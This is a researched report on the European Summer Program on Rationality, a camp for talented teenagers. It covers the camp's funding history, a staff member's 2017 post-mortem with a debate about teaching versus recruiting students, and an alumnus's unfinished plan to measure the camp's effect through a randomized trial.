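# Public reports and retrospectives on the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR)

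## The camp's beginnings and the first standards for judging it, 2016 to 2017

The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) is a residential camp for mathematically talented students aged 16 to 19 from any country. It teaches what the organizers call applied rationality, meaning how to work things out and make good decisions. According to ESPR's *FAQ*, the camp now lasts ten days and usually has around 30 students and a dozen staff. Students pay nothing for teaching, meals or lodging, and can apply for travel scholarships. Sessions cover information theory, cryptography, game theory, judgment under uncertainty, communication skills and AI. Students also run their own sessions, and one year they arranged an online talk by Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur.

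The first camp took place in Oxford in 2016 as EuroSPARC. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a US nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, modeled it on a California camp for high school students, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), and ran it. The camp was renamed ESPR in 2017 because the European and American teams had few people in common, as CFAR (2017) explained in a retrospective on that year. The 2017 and 2018 camps also took place in the UK. In May 2019 CFAR announced that ESPR would become a separate organization under Jan Kulveit, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, and operations moved to a new Czech entity. Since 2023 the camp and its sister programs have operated as FABRIC, a Prague nonprofit.

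CFAR took its name in 2012 and mostly ran workshops to help adults avoid known cognitive biases and form better mental habits. SPARC began that summer with an eight-day camp in Berkeley and soon grew to nearly two weeks. Its classes fell into two groups, one mathematical and one closer to CFAR's workshops. EuroSPARC had much the same structure but leaned slightly more toward the second group.

Two communities come up often in this history. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and act on the ways of doing the most good, and its members discuss their work on a website called the EA Forum. The rationalist community gathers around LessWrong, a community blog that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who want to reason better. Many people belong to both communities, and both take a strong interest in the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky's organization, the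 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent staff to teach at the 2017 camp, according to a brief mention in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

### What the organizers have published

A search of LessWrong and the EA Forum finds no organizers' reports on any year's camp, although people in these circles often write up their projects there, including the failures.

The EA Forum's tag page for the camp, *European Summer Program on Rationality*, lists only two posts. One is a 2021 call for outreach proposals from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the early camps. The other, from December 2022, urges ESPR to return a chateau paid for by FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed a month earlier. The page also gives a funding figure of $510,000 as of July 2022, which matches a single grant that Open Philanthropy made directly to ESPR after the split from CFAR.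 That figure leaves out $460,000 that reached the camp through CFAR in 2016 and 2017.

The organizers' posts on LessWrong are mainly calls for applications, including *Rationality camps in Oxford for 16-20 yo* and FABRIC's *Apply to ESPR and PAIR* and *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026* (PAIR is a sister camp on AI). They describe what the team offered and to whom, but not the results.

Two former students who later worked at the camp have written about it at length, both unofficially. Shen (2017) reviewed the 2017 camp from the staff side in *Unofficial ESPR Post-mortem*, and remarked in the comments that this was the only public write-up by anyone who had worked on ESPR. A year later, Nuño Sempere drafted *ESPR-Evaluation Writeup*, a plan for measuring the camp's effect, but left it unfinished.

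Shen had survey results, so somebody had asked the students what they thought. Publishing such feedback was not taboo. *Epistea Summer Experiment (ESE)*, which the organizers of another European workshop for rationalists published on LessWrong, includes participants' feedback and an account of the organizers' mistakes. It also notes that ESPR successfully reused some of the activities. Nobody seems to have published a similar report on ESPR.

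CFAR, which was responsible for the camp in its first years, came closest to assessing it, but its 2017 retrospective gave ESPR only a few sentences. They cover the camp's origin in SPARC, the similar format and age group, the change of name and the move to London, and the retrospective then goes on to the annual alumni reunion. CFAR wrote more about a three-day workshop it gave 14 people before an EA conference, and included what several of them said about it afterwards. It admitted that it had little follow-up data on those 14 because it was putting most of its measuring effort into its introductory workshops for adults. That may well explain why it said so little about ESPR too, though CFAR did not say so.

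### The 2016 pilot and its three questions

There is no report from the organizers, so the earliest standards for judging the camp are those its funder wrote. In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave CFAR $1,035,000 over two years, including $120,000 to pilot EuroSPARC, an eight-day program with 10 instructors and about 20 students.

That works out at about $6,000 per student, or $750 per student per day. This is a lot for a summer camp, but there was one instructor for every two students, and the grant covered everyone's travel and the instructors' time, including preparation. The camp itself cost slightly less, because part of the budget was a reserve for unexpected expenses, and CFAR could put whatever was left toward its general expenses. Open Philanthropy thought EuroSPARC was unlikely to happen that summer without the money.

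The foundation said that CFAR's management and operations were below the standard it normally expected of grantees, and it made renewal of the wider grant depend partly on better bookkeeping and published measures of impact. It gave the money anyway, mainly because it believed that CFAR's workshops had drawn talented people into causes that effective altruists care about, particularly AI risk. Its evidence was a handful of cases. CFAR seemed to have played a part in founding the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, and a CFAR summer program had found researchers for MIRI. The founder of Wave, a startup that makes remittances cheaper, said CFAR had influenced the company's success.

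At the end of its write-up Open Philanthropy listed the questions it meant to come back to. Three of them were about EuroSPARC:

- Did the camp attract a good group of students?
- Did the students enjoy it?
- Did SPARC's instructors think it had been a success overall?

All three questions could have been answered within a week of the students going home, and none of them measures a later effect. The first is about admissions and advertising, since a camp can attract brilliant teenagers and teach them nothing. Enjoyment matters because unhappy students don't recommend a camp to their friends, but many enjoyable camps have no lasting effect. The instructors could at least have taken learning into account in their verdict. They were also colleagues from the camp on which CFAR had modeled this one, so they were well placed to compare the two but not very likely to be harsh. Open Philanthropy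 set no threshold for any of the three answers.

The same list included more demanding questions about other programs, but none like them about EuroSPARC. One question was how many of CFAR's adult alumni had changed their plans because of CFAR, and which changes were the most significant. Another was how likely people on workshop scholarships would have been to come without one. A third was whether MIRI had hired anyone as a result of the programs on AI risk.

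This is defensible because EuroSPARC was a pilot, and a pilot should first test whether the camp can be run at all. A 17-year-old is also years away from the career decisions that CFAR's adult workshops hoped to influence, so asking students in the autumn of 2016 whether their plans had changed would have produced mostly noise. But this reasoning only applies to the first year. It implies that somebody should write down the harder questions when the pilot becomes a program, then go back to the 2016 students once they are old enough to have made some choices.

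No published answer to the three easy questions has turned up. The retrospective has no results for either camp. When Open Philanthropy renewed CFAR's general funding in January 2018, it wrote in *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2018)* that CFAR had largely met its milestones for organizational improvement, but it did not mention EuroSPARC. The organizers called EuroSPARC "acclaimed" when they advertised its successor, but did not say who had acclaimed it. The best indirect sign that the pilot went well is that the foundation soon paid for a bigger camp. Funders do drop pilots that go badly, so this is some evidence, but it is far from conclusive because a good impression of the staff or a general enthusiasm for SPARC could have led to the same decision.

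### The 2017 grant

In May 2017, Open Philanthropy gave CFAR a larger grant, $340,000 over two years, for ESPR, which it described as a two-week workshop for about 40 students aged 16 to 19. If the money was split evenly, each camp had $170,000, or $4,250 per student. That was over a quarter less per student than before, and the camp had grown from eight days to about fourteen, so the cost per student per day fell from $750 to roughly $300.

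The real saving was probably smaller. Open Philanthropy did not say that its grant covered the whole budget, and the figure may not include time put in by other organizations' staff. The rough percentages in Shen's review also suggest that attendance in 2017 was nearer 30 than 40. With 30 students, the grant comes to about $5,700 each, which is close to the pilot's cost per student.

Open Philanthropy published one paragraph of reasoning for the grant. It was excited about the grant because it expected ESPR to "orient participants to problems that we believe to be high impact", and thought the camp might lead them to do more good in the world. It mentioned that it had funded SPARC before, but not that it had funded the EuroSPARC pilot or how the pilot had gone.

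This standard was much more ambitious than the one from 2016. It concerned what students went on to care about and do, so the camp could fail it even if every student enjoyed the program. It was also much harder to apply. "Orient" might mean that a student heard a talk about AI risk, or that she chose a different degree because of it. To check even the weaker version, the organizers would have had to ask students before and after the camp which problems they thought most important. Checking the stronger version would have taken years of follow-up and some idea of what similar students did without the camp, because a teenager who applies to a rationality program may have been likely to make the same choices anyway. This time the foundation published no follow-up questions.

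The wider context shows which problems Open Philanthropy had in mind. Its main funding partner, Good Ventures, lists the grant in *CFAR — European Summer Program on Rationality* under work "aimed at growing and empowering the effective altruism community". The general CFAR renewal of January 2018 had a similar standard, under which Open Philanthropy would judge CFAR mainly on whether it could provide adequate evidence that its programs improved people's career trajectories. It is unclear whether a camp with a separate grant counted toward that.

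Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC*, also from January 2018, gives a further hint about the thinking. It says that SPARC, the American camp, is expected to expand the horizons of "some students with extremely high potential". The word "some" is probably important. If the funder was betting on a few exceptional people, an average across all the students, whether of enjoyment or of anything else, could not show whether the bet had succeeded. A camp could look mediocre in a survey and still be worth the money because of one person. Unfortunately, this also makes the hope very hard to refute, since that person could still turn up later.

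### What the applicants read

The organizers described the camp rather differently to prospective students in their call for applications, which a blog reposted in February 2017 as *European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR)* (2017). They invited high school students with "exceptionally strong reasoning skills and a desire to understand our world", and promised a curriculum that included mathematics, cognitive science, social analysis, and artificial intelligence, with guest speakers from various fields. Their stated "ultimate goal" was to show how rigorous, quantitative skills can be useful outside the classroom. They gave two examples of questions students would take up, one about understanding our own behavior and one about thinking more clearly to achieve our goals.

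The call mentions neither effective altruism nor high-impact problems. The goals it refers to seem to be the ones students already have, while Open Philanthropy hoped that some of those goals would change.

The gap between the call and the grant is weak evidence that the organizers misled applicants. The call went out three months before the grant's award date in May, so the organizers were not telling the funder one thing while hiding it from teenagers at the same time. The sentence about orienting participants gives the foundation's own expectation and doesn't show that the organizers had promised that result. A camp can honestly teach clear thinking while its funder hopes that clear thinkers will end up worrying about AI. The call also named CFAR as the sponsor, and CFAR had announced its new focus on AI safety on LessWrong two months earlier, so an applicant who looked it up could have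 got some idea of its priorities.

Still, that is a lot to expect a 16-year-old to work out. Open Philanthropy had already explained in 2016 that it was interested in CFAR's workshops mainly because they could bring people into effective altruism or strengthen their ties to it. A student or parent might reasonably have wanted to know this before accepting a free place, and one sentence in the call would have been enough to tell them.

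CFAR was more open with its own readers. In its *May Newsletter* (2018), which was full of news for alumni of its adult workshops, CFAR invited high school students interested in "math, cognition, world-saving, and rationality" to apply for the next camp.

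## A staff member's post-mortem of the 2017 camp

Owen Shen attended EuroSPARC as a student in 2016 and joined the staff a year later. Before the 2017 camp, Shen did part of the admissions work, including interviews, and handled communications and some logistics. During the camp, Shen was a counselor. LessWrong's *Postmortems & Retrospectives* list dates Shen's post-mortem to 25 October 2017, about two months after the students went home. It got 29 points and nine comments, which is low for that list.

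Shen began by saying that the opinions were personal and did not reflect the views of ESPR or CFAR. The comments include a further warning that one person's opinions were influencing the whole discussion because no other staff member had given a public account, and that other staff had different leanings. Shen was among the staff who most wanted students to take up effective altruism and rationality. This matters for the figures in the post because some are Shen's own judgments of who did well.

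Classes and talks covered machine learning, cognitive psychology, effective altruism, cryptocurrencies and salsa dancing, and several students taught classes of their own. Staff rescued the camp from setbacks that could have ended it, though Shen did not say what these were. But volunteers left, people came into conflict, and it was unclear whether the students had learned much they could identify.

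### How many students benefited

When staff asked participants how glad they were to have come, 72% answered 9 or 10 out of 10, which is the firmest figure in the post. This good score is the closest thing to a public answer to Open Philanthropy's question about whether students enjoyed the camp, although the foundation had asked about the 2016 pilot. Shen did not say how many students answered, or when. The number was probably not 30, because 21 high scores would be 70% and 22 would be 73%. It could have been 25 if a few students skipped the survey, since 18 out of 25 is exactly 72%, or it could have been 32, since 23 out of 32 rounds to 72%.

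Shen's other two figures are estimates based on survey data and first-hand impressions. About 67% of the students, or roughly 20 people, came away with "some kind of takeaway", and about 17%, or roughly 6, got a lot out of the camp in terms of EA and rationality. These estimates imply different group sizes, since 20 is 67% of 30 but 6 is 17% of 35. The mismatch is probably due to loose rounding, but it means the figures aren't reliable to within a person or two.

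"Some kind of takeaway" is also a low bar for two weeks of intensive teaching, and by this estimate a third of the students did not meet it. Shen did not say how much of the estimate came from the survey. Shen also did not define a takeaway, so a student who had a wonderful time but could not name anything specific they gained might have counted either way.

### Students who already knew the ideas

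The 17% is the figure closest to what the funder hoped for, but Shen soon undercut it by adding that most of the students who turned out well by EA and rationalist standards had known about these ideas before they arrived. The same seemed to be true of the 2016 students, including Shen.

If these are the same 5 or 6 people, "most" leaves at most two who were new to the ideas. Two newcomers out of about 30 would be a small result for a camp meant to introduce people to new ideas. Shen judged students by how well they fitted EA and rationalist ideals, and a student who had spent a year reading LessWrong would have fitted them fairly well on the first morning. Without the students' answers from before the camp, there is no way to tell what it added, so we can't conclude that it worked only on those who were already interested, or that it did nothing for them either.

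Shen also left out how many students had prior exposure in total. If 6 had it and 4 of those did well, the camp looks very effective for that group and nearly useless for everyone else. If 20 had it, 4 successes are much less impressive, and the newcomers did about as well.

One commenter asked whether the students with prior exposure would have become involved anyway. Shen thought most would not have become more involved, because many lived in places without a strong local community, and location seemed to be a large obstacle. The camp let them think about these questions with people their own age who cared about the same things, which had been one of its main benefits for Shen in 2016. Shen was quite unsure about this and acknowledged a probable bias toward people with similar views.

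The camp's effect on Shen is also hard to judge. The post credits the 2016 camp with drawing Shen deeper into these ideas, while the comments give living in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both communities are strong, as one of the main reasons Shen got involved early. Both may be true, in which case even Shen, a grateful alumnus, cannot say how much of the change was due to the camp.

A participant from 2017 then replied with a counterexample. This student had already been involved in EA and would have stayed involved without ESPR, even without the good community nearby. The student added in an edit that the camp had not changed their willingness to give significant time and money to EA, but might increase how much they interacted with others in the movement. They also suggested that Shen put the question in a survey.

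This is only one student's account, and people are not very reliable about what they would have done otherwise. Still, it is more direct evidence than Shen's impression of what a whole group would have done, and it means at least one apparent success should probably not count as an effect of the camp on someone's commitment. Shen said that newcomers suddenly becoming very involved would be a reason to admit more of them, but that it was not clear this had happened so far. No survey results on this point have turned up.

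### Which students were worth admitting

Shen proposed four ways in which admitting a particular student could turn out to have been a good decision, and ranked them by how hard they are to measure. From easiest to hardest, they are:

1. The student made the camp better for others.
2. The student came away with something concrete, such as a new outlook on life.
3. The student gained more than they would have from their other options for the summer.
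4. The student goes on to do good in the world, for example by founding a startup that provides free internet access worldwide.

The 67% and 17% estimates cover only what students got out of the camp, so they fall under concrete takeaways. Students' contributions to the camp are easier to observe because counselors see them every day, and a student who learned little could still have been a good choice for what they contributed. Comparing the camp with a student's other options requires some idea of how their summer would have gone without it.

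Shen's list omits how much *more* good a student does because of the camp, which a funder would want to know. Shen treated later good deeds as a measure in its own right, but a brilliant 17-year-old may well found that startup without ever hearing of ESPR. Measuring the difference the camp makes combines the two hardest measures and is harder than either.

Shen's views on admissions had also changed. The camp had looked for high achievers, such as students who had done well in national and international mathematics competitions. Shen now thought that, for anyone who cares about impact, it was generally worth giving up some technical ability to get students who already knew about EA or rationality. Shen also thought admissions should give more weight to attitude, relative to aptitude, than before, but noted that two camps might be too small a sample to support these conclusions.

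A bigger problem for the argument is that Shen suspected, elsewhere in the post, that careful selection made little difference. The staff had tried to predict which applicants would contribute most, and were only sometimes right. Choosing different students would probably have produced about the same 67% and 17%, because openness to "crazy-sounding ideas", which Shen put at 30% or more of what ESPR is, seemed to be spread evenly among the applicants. Much of the filtering had already happened through where the camp advertised, and the 20th best candidate might not have been very different from the 50th.

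It is hard to believe both that the same share of students will do well whoever gets in and that prior exposure predicts who does well. If it does predict this, choosing more students with prior exposure should raise the share. One way to reconcile the two views is that the staff were bad at guessing who would be lively company but could easily have asked what applicants had read. In that case the new policy would raise the share above 17%, but partly by admitting people who need the camp less.

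Shen was more confident about rejections, and thought most of the people turned down after an interview were probably not that great. Shen was also the interviewer, and the post has no information on what happened to those applicants, so this is almost impossible to test.

### What Shen would have changed

Many of the post's lessons have nothing to do with effective altruism and would apply to most volunteer-run camps.

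The first concerns the range of classes. Some staff had pushed to make the camp less directly about rationality and EA, and Shen came to agree with many of their concerns. But each new topic took attention from the others, and students found it harder to tell what was important. They often said they had no idea how to explain the camp to their family and friends. Shen thought this might be a bad sign, although a student might equally say it after the best two weeks of their life. A broad program gives everyone a better chance of finding something that suits them, but the staff never told students to treat it that way and gave them little help organizing what they had learned.

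The students also came from more countries than in 2016. Many of them called this one of the best things about the camp, but it made communication harder, and the staff had not planned enough for that. English worked less well as a common language, and students had different expectations of how to behave toward a teacher. Shen thought this was the simplest explanation for why the camp was less cohesive than the year before.

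A vague mission statement was behind the argument over topics. Everyone on the staff could agree with it, so it hid their different aims. Shen wanted students to get more into EA and rationality. Others wanted a more playful camp where students could explore many ideas without having any of them pushed on them. The staff ended up discussing the camp's values while it was running. If they had stated their aims earlier, Shen argued, they could have compromised in advance, and people would have known what they were getting in return for their work.

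Student projects worked better. In Lightning Talks, each student spoke for about two minutes on any subject, with topics including English tea and Freud. In Social Engineering, students went into London and tried to persuade companies to do nice things for them. Students also gave each other quests and taught afternoon classes. The results included free lunches, a guest speaker and an analysis of humor. Shen thought the camp should have had far more such projects because it still favored learning over doing.

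Shen offered this theory in opposition to another, that most of the value comes from putting clever people in the same place and that the classes matter much less. The evidence in the post does little to show which is right. Teenagers who enjoy roaming London together in search of a free lunch may be learning to take initiative, or they may just be making friends. Shen also believed that most of the benefit came from a few events that were hard to identify in advance, so every activity had to be good.

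The section on staff is the most specific and seems the most heartfelt. When the camp began, the staff still had not agreed who was responsible for what. People with the same title did very different jobs, and the benefits of a role often did not match the effort. Some volunteers did much more than they had signed up for and then wanted something in return, such as a chance at a different role. The camp couldn't always grant this, because an excellent instructor may be of little use in operations.

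Transport was Shen's main example. Shortly before the camp, somebody had to work out how the students would get there. Shen had some spare time and put the available information into a spreadsheet. The next transport task also went to Shen, because Shen had done the last one. Each task made the job harder to share, since a helper would first need to learn everything that had happened so far, so it always seemed quicker for Shen to carry on alone. That may have been true of each task, but training a second person early would have saved time overall.

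Shen concluded that leaving tasks open to everyone punishes whoever acts first, and now favored explicit, top-down assignment. That seems right for a short camp with fixed deadlines. Shen was one of the people who felt badly treated, and colleagues might have described events differently, but another staff member's account offers some support. Nuño Sempere wrote in *ESPR Postmortem 2018* (2018) that the two people in charge of operations had done great compared with the year before. Sempere also felt that the camp had made too little use of Shen's post-mortem and its files from earlier years, so the improvement may have been due more to the people running operations than to lessons from 2017.

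### Teaching or recruiting

The longest exchange in the comments was about the camp's purpose. Shen had originally wanted it to produce people who would work on problems in EA and rationality. After talking to colleagues who objected, Shen now thought the point was "to get more people thinking altruistically", with effectiveness and rationality as welcome extras. Shen had also become less certain that the EA and rationalist frameworks were correct, and more realistic about how many students would adopt them.

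This was meant as a softer position, but it alarmed one commenter, who argued that if altruism was the real goal, advertising the camp as a program on rationality misled applicants. The commenter thought that honest advertising would attract few people, mostly those who were already altruistic. The commenter had once helped a Christian organization run children's holidays, with lessons in computer programming and some religious content. Many on that team had seen the holidays as a way to win converts. This had made the commenter uncomfortable at the time, and ESPR now caused the same discomfort.

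The critic did not mind staff hoping that students would become more altruistic, but objected to making this the purpose of an event that students attended for another reason. The critic said the post sounded as if this had happened, but did not claim that it had. Several other passages contributed to this impression, including one about whether to "rope newcomers into the community" and an argument for making sure that the smartest people of the future have good ethics.

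Shen replied that the post had confused one person's goals with the camp's. Other staff had raised the same concerns and resisted any attempt to push an agenda. Two guest speakers had talked about effective altruism and existential risk, but the classes had mostly covered the advertised mathematical and psychological subjects. Shen had been too busy keeping the camp running to promote anything, and had just tried to be a good counselor. Students had rated Shen the easiest staff member to interact with.

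The critic found this only partly reassuring, because it meant that the camp had kept its promise thanks to the people who happened to be on the staff. With more enthusiasts it might have broken that promise, and with a different staff the same setup could recruit for the Catholic Church. The critic also predicted that if a camp became a recruiting tool, the staff who minded would leave and the enthusiasts would be in charge. The camp would then get a reputation for dishonesty, lose its best applicants and fail even at recruiting. ESPR was still inviting applications for 2026, but this hardly tests the prediction, which only applied to a camp that became a recruiting tool.

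Shen conceded that pushing an ideology hard would not work in the long run, and that "claiming one thing and having camp be about another thing is Bad". Shen also disowned the argument about the ethics of the smartest people, had doubts about the remark on crazy-sounding ideas, and agreed that it would be a mistake to act fully on the post's views about impact at ESPR. Shen still thought it would be great if more students got into EA and rationality, and the critic agreed.

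The critic was right that a camp should not hide its main purpose from the teenagers who attend, and Shen more or less conceded this. The critic also argued that if many staff shared these concerns, the camp must have looked to them like recruitment in disguise. This argument is weaker, because the staff may have objected to a proposal during planning, as one would hope good staff would.

Of the two, only Shen was at the camp in August 2017, and the account is fairly credible because Shen brought up the talks on EA and existential risk unprompted. But Shen was defending friends and a project, and admitted that the defense might look suspect in hindsight. A student who returned as a junior counselor in 2018 gave a slightly different impression. In a passage Sempere quoted in *On an RCT for ESPR*, an unfinished 2018 draft, the student thought the camp had increased participants' future impact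 by introducing them to effective altruism, and that this effect was probably stronger in 2017, because they remembered more material that year on existential risk and on choosing between causes. The student clearly approved, and these memories are compatible with two talks and some conversation, but they suggest that the ideas were more noticeable than Shen's reply implied.

Neither side mentioned the camp's funding, which would have supported the critic's argument that good intentions among the staff were not enough and that the camp's incentives had to match them. Open Philanthropy had made its grant hoping for something similar to recruitment, so at least one large incentive worked against those intentions. Shen could still fairly say that the desire to recruit was personal and that colleagues had resisted it.

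Shen reports that the camp largely taught what it had advertised, so the fair complaint is that the call for applications left out the funder's hopes. According to Sempere's draft, the staff were still "grappling" in 2018 with where to draw the line between presenting an important problem and indoctrinating impressionable young people.

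## An alumnus's plan to measure the camp's effect, 2018

In 2018 Sempere, by then a junior counselor, tried to work out whether anyone could measure ESPR's effect on its students. That summer he took an online course on evaluating social programs from J-PAL, an MIT research center that specializes in anti-poverty programs. According to his CV, in September he worked on a randomized controlled trial (RCT) for ESPR, which would admit some applicants by chance and compare them with the rest. He did this at the EA Hotel, a place in Blackpool for people working on effective altruist projects. The Times met him there when he was 19 and reported him saying that he could never have continued the work without the hotel.

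He never finished it. At the top of the main draft, *ESPR-Evaluation Writeup*, he described his state of mind as "cognitive dissonance", told readers to delay any decision based on what they had read, and asked them not to distribute it until he was much surer of his conclusions. The drafts stayed in a public code repository. No version has turned up on LessWrong or the EA Forum, nor has a later revision of his views. The Centre for Effective Altruism gave him a grant in 2019 to continue the trial, but no results seem to have come out of it. The closest thing he posted on the Forum is probably *A review of two free online MIT Global Poverty courses* (Sempere, 2020), which reviews J-PAL's courses.

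The teenager who wrote these notes was new to the subject and did not want people to rely on them, but some of the reasoning is good and the arithmetic is easy to check.

### How the camp was supposed to work

Sempere found little evidence on ESPR itself beyond a plausible story about how it might help. The story came from the returning student who remembered more talk of existential risk in 2017, and who apparently wrote it in 15 minutes. In the student's view, the camp teaches clever people to avoid stupid mistakes. Betting and prediction markets make them less overconfident, a class on "units of exchange" makes them less likely to waste time or money, and the habit of asking for examples stops people from hiding behind abstract terms. The student also thought that participants get better at noticing what goes on in their own heads, and that after two weeks with ambitious people, some start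 to consider options such as founding a startup or working on AI alignment.

The student had met very bright people elsewhere and thought that two weeks at ESPR would have rid them of certain beliefs. Nobody had tested whether it would. Sempere considered the story solid, but pointed out that William MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* describes many charities that turned out not to work despite having equally convincing stories.

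### What CFAR had measured

With so little evidence available, Sempere turned to CFAR's studies of its own workshops. In *On an RCT for ESPR* he reasoned that if dividing pupils by level helps them learn to read in India, it probably helps in Kenya too. Similarly, he argued, strong evidence that CFAR's workshops work would make testing ESPR less urgent.

The most rigorous of these studies, *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015), surveyed people about a week before a four-day CFAR workshop and again about a year later. Of the 196 who answered the first survey, 135 answered the second. Thirteen of 24 measures improved by a statistically significant amount. Life satisfaction rose by 0.17 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile of the original group to about the 57th. Income and working hours did not change significantly. The student's first example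 of what ESPR improves, how well people's confidence matches their accuracy, also did not change significantly. The study was probably too small to detect a change in that measure.

Keys had no control group because CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year. That would have been expensive, and going without a control group allowed a much larger sample. CFAR had run a small RCT in 2012, but Sempere could not find it. CFAR said it had not written up the results because the trial was too small to learn much from, and later conceded that not writing them up had been a mistake.

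Without a control group, anything else that changes in people's lives during the year can look like an effect of the workshop. People may also sign up when they feel stuck and then recover as they would have anyway. Those who gained nothing may ignore the second survey. J-PAL's course slides alarmed Sempere because they showed that a weaker design can give an effect four or five times as large as an RCT of the same program, or an effect of similar size in the opposite direction. Errors that large could easily obscure an increase of 0.17.

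Keys had anticipated most of this. If everyone who skipped the second survey had gained nothing, the true effects would be 69% of the reported ones. Happiness and life satisfaction don't normally rise during people's twenties. Conscientiousness normally rises by about 0.03 standard deviations a year, but the participants' conscientiousness rose by 0.24. People who answered after 15 months had improved no more than those who answered after six, so there was no sign of steady growth unrelated to the workshop. CFAR's staff also thought, on average, that people arrived at a slightly high point in their lives, which would make the results look worse.

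These are good checks, and Sempere could have given them more credit, but they don't transfer well to ESPR. The average participant in Keys's study was nearly 27. A 17-year-old may leave home, start university and make a new set of friends within a year of the camp, so a before-and-after comparison would be much less convincing.

An RCT would not solve every problem either. People who have just learned that it is wise to plan for obstacles may start saying they do, even if they don't. Keys pointed out that a control group that attends nothing doesn't help with this, because the worry is about how people answer after a workshop. CFAR was therefore also surveying participants' friends. Sempere intended to use a 15-to-30-minute survey he had written himself, which would have needed a similar check.

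### Testimonials and guesses about what might have been

Sempere liked CFAR's newer evidence less. CFAR (2017) had asked alumni whether CFAR had increased their positive impact on the world, and staff judged from the answers that 159 of 894 alumni had a higher expected impact because of it. Staff counted 13 of the 159 mainly because they had worked with CFAR, ESPR or SPARC, so helping to run the camp could itself count as a success. The 159 included 32% of the alumni whom CFAR knew to have been part of the EA or rationalist community beforehand, compared with 14% of the others. Shen saw a similar pattern among the students in 2017.

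CFAR also asked 29 of its highest-impact alumni for interviews and wrote profiles of 22. It left out five because CFAR did not seem to have affected their paths much. That makes sense for learning how the workshops help people, but it means the profiles can't show how often the workshops help. CFAR admitted that this method would also tend to miss anyone CFAR had steered away from better work.

CFAR had published an earlier set of case studies in January 2017 (CFAR, 2017), which included alumni's own guesses about how their lives would have gone without CFAR. One researcher at MIRI thought CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working there from about 30% to about 60%, but didn't expect to be well calibrated on such questions. Sempere called this kind of estimate a "swamp", with error bars so wide that most of the supposed impact probably came from the uncertainty. Evaluators do use such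 guesses when an RCT is not an option, as Mueller and Gaus (2018) note in *Treatment Effect Estimation Using Self-Estimated Counterfactuals Under Varying Conditions*, but CFAR's guesses came from people who liked it.

Sempere's best argument was a comparison with Nonviolent Communication, a method for expressing feelings and needs without conflict. Its supporters also have a sensible theory and many glowing testimonials. A review of 13 studies found none that had assigned people at random. Sempere thought it quite likely that the courses, which cost around $3,000, were not much more effective than the $15 book. If both good and mediocre programs can collect such testimonials, a funder can learn very little from them.

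One of CFAR's success stories, the discussion platform Arbital, had failed by the time Sempere wrote. To his credit, he didn't make much of this, since he had not learned much from the fact that a lively person had attended CFAR and then founded something.

### The charge against funders

Sempere argued that Open Philanthropy might be giving ESPR a perverse incentive, to the extent that it preferred case studies now to stronger evidence two to five years later. A camp with 20 to 30 students a year needs several years to learn anything from a trial, but it can collect testimonials by the end of the week. A trial can also come out badly, so the safest course for the camp is never to test whether it works. He added that a funder would also do harm by treating every attempt to improve as an admission of failure.

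He offered no evidence in the drafts that Open Philanthropy had this preference. The charge is plausible and fits the public record, since ESPR received further grants in 2019 and 2022 without a published trial. But a grantmaker may know more than it publishes, and one that is betting on a few exceptional students has some reason to look at individual cases.

### How many students a trial would need

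A trial's minimal detectable effect is the smallest true effect that it is likely to pick up. For n₁ students at the camp and n₂ in the control group, it is approximately:

minimal detectable effect = (1.96 + 1.28) × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The result is in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5% if the camp has no effect, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real effect of the calculated size. The square root accounts for chance differences between the people in each group, and halving it takes four times as many people.

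With 20 students in each group, the square root is 0.316, and multiplying by 3.24 gives 1.02. Sempere (2018), in *Power calculations*, used statistical software that also allows for uncertainty about how much people vary, so his figures are slightly higher for small groups:

| Length of trial | Camp students | Control students | Formula | Sempere's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 | 20 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
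| 1 year | 30 | 60 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 4 years | 80 | 80 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 4 years | 120 | 240 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

An effect of 1.05 would lift an average student to about the 85th percentile, more than anyone should expect from a summer camp. After four years, the trial could detect a rise to about the 70th percentile, or to the 64th if everyone answered the surveys. To detect an effect of 0.2, it would need about 526 people in each group. With two control students for each camper, it would need nearly 400 campers, which would take 13 years at 30 campers a year.

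Sempere's pessimistic case is slightly inconsistent. He says it assumes answers from 66% of both groups, but it has only 20 control students a year, a third of the 60 he planned for. With 40 a year, four years would be enough to detect an effect of 0.44. Surveying everyone before the camp and adjusting for their first answers would also make smaller effects detectable. Keys's figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.55 between people's life satisfaction scores a year apart, so the adjustment would lower the smallest detectable effect in the best case from 0.36 to about 0.30.

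Even an effect of 0.36 is large compared with CFAR's results, since only two of the 24 effects in Keys's study were clearly larger. These were changes in how people said they approached projects and in whether their emotions helped them. Keys said both results deserve less trust because the workshop teaches people which answer is desirable. The trial would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting a rise in life satisfaction as large as CFAR's. ESPR might have larger effects because it lasts longer than a CFAR workshop, but this is speculative.

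The trial would also have trouble detecting effects on the outcomes the funder cared about. Shen's figure for students who did well by EA and rationalist standards was 17%. If it would have been half that without the camp, then the camp doubled it, but the trial would still miss this effect about a third of the time, even with four years of perfect data.

Sempere put the cost of each camp at upwards of $150,000, or about $5,000 per student. Four camps would cost at least $600,000, yet the trial would more often than not miss a lasting improvement of 0.2, which might well be worth $5,000 to a student. He nevertheless thought three years would probably be enough to detect an effect large enough to justify the expense. But he had not worked out how large that effect would have to be, so we cannot tell whether three years is enough. He said that someone should decide the size beforehand.

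### Why the staff might have refused

Persuading the staff was perhaps harder than the arithmetic. If two applicants stood out as the most promising, the trial would ideally admit one and reject the other. Sempere expected great resentment if anyone forced this on the staff, and thought the trial could not go ahead without their support.

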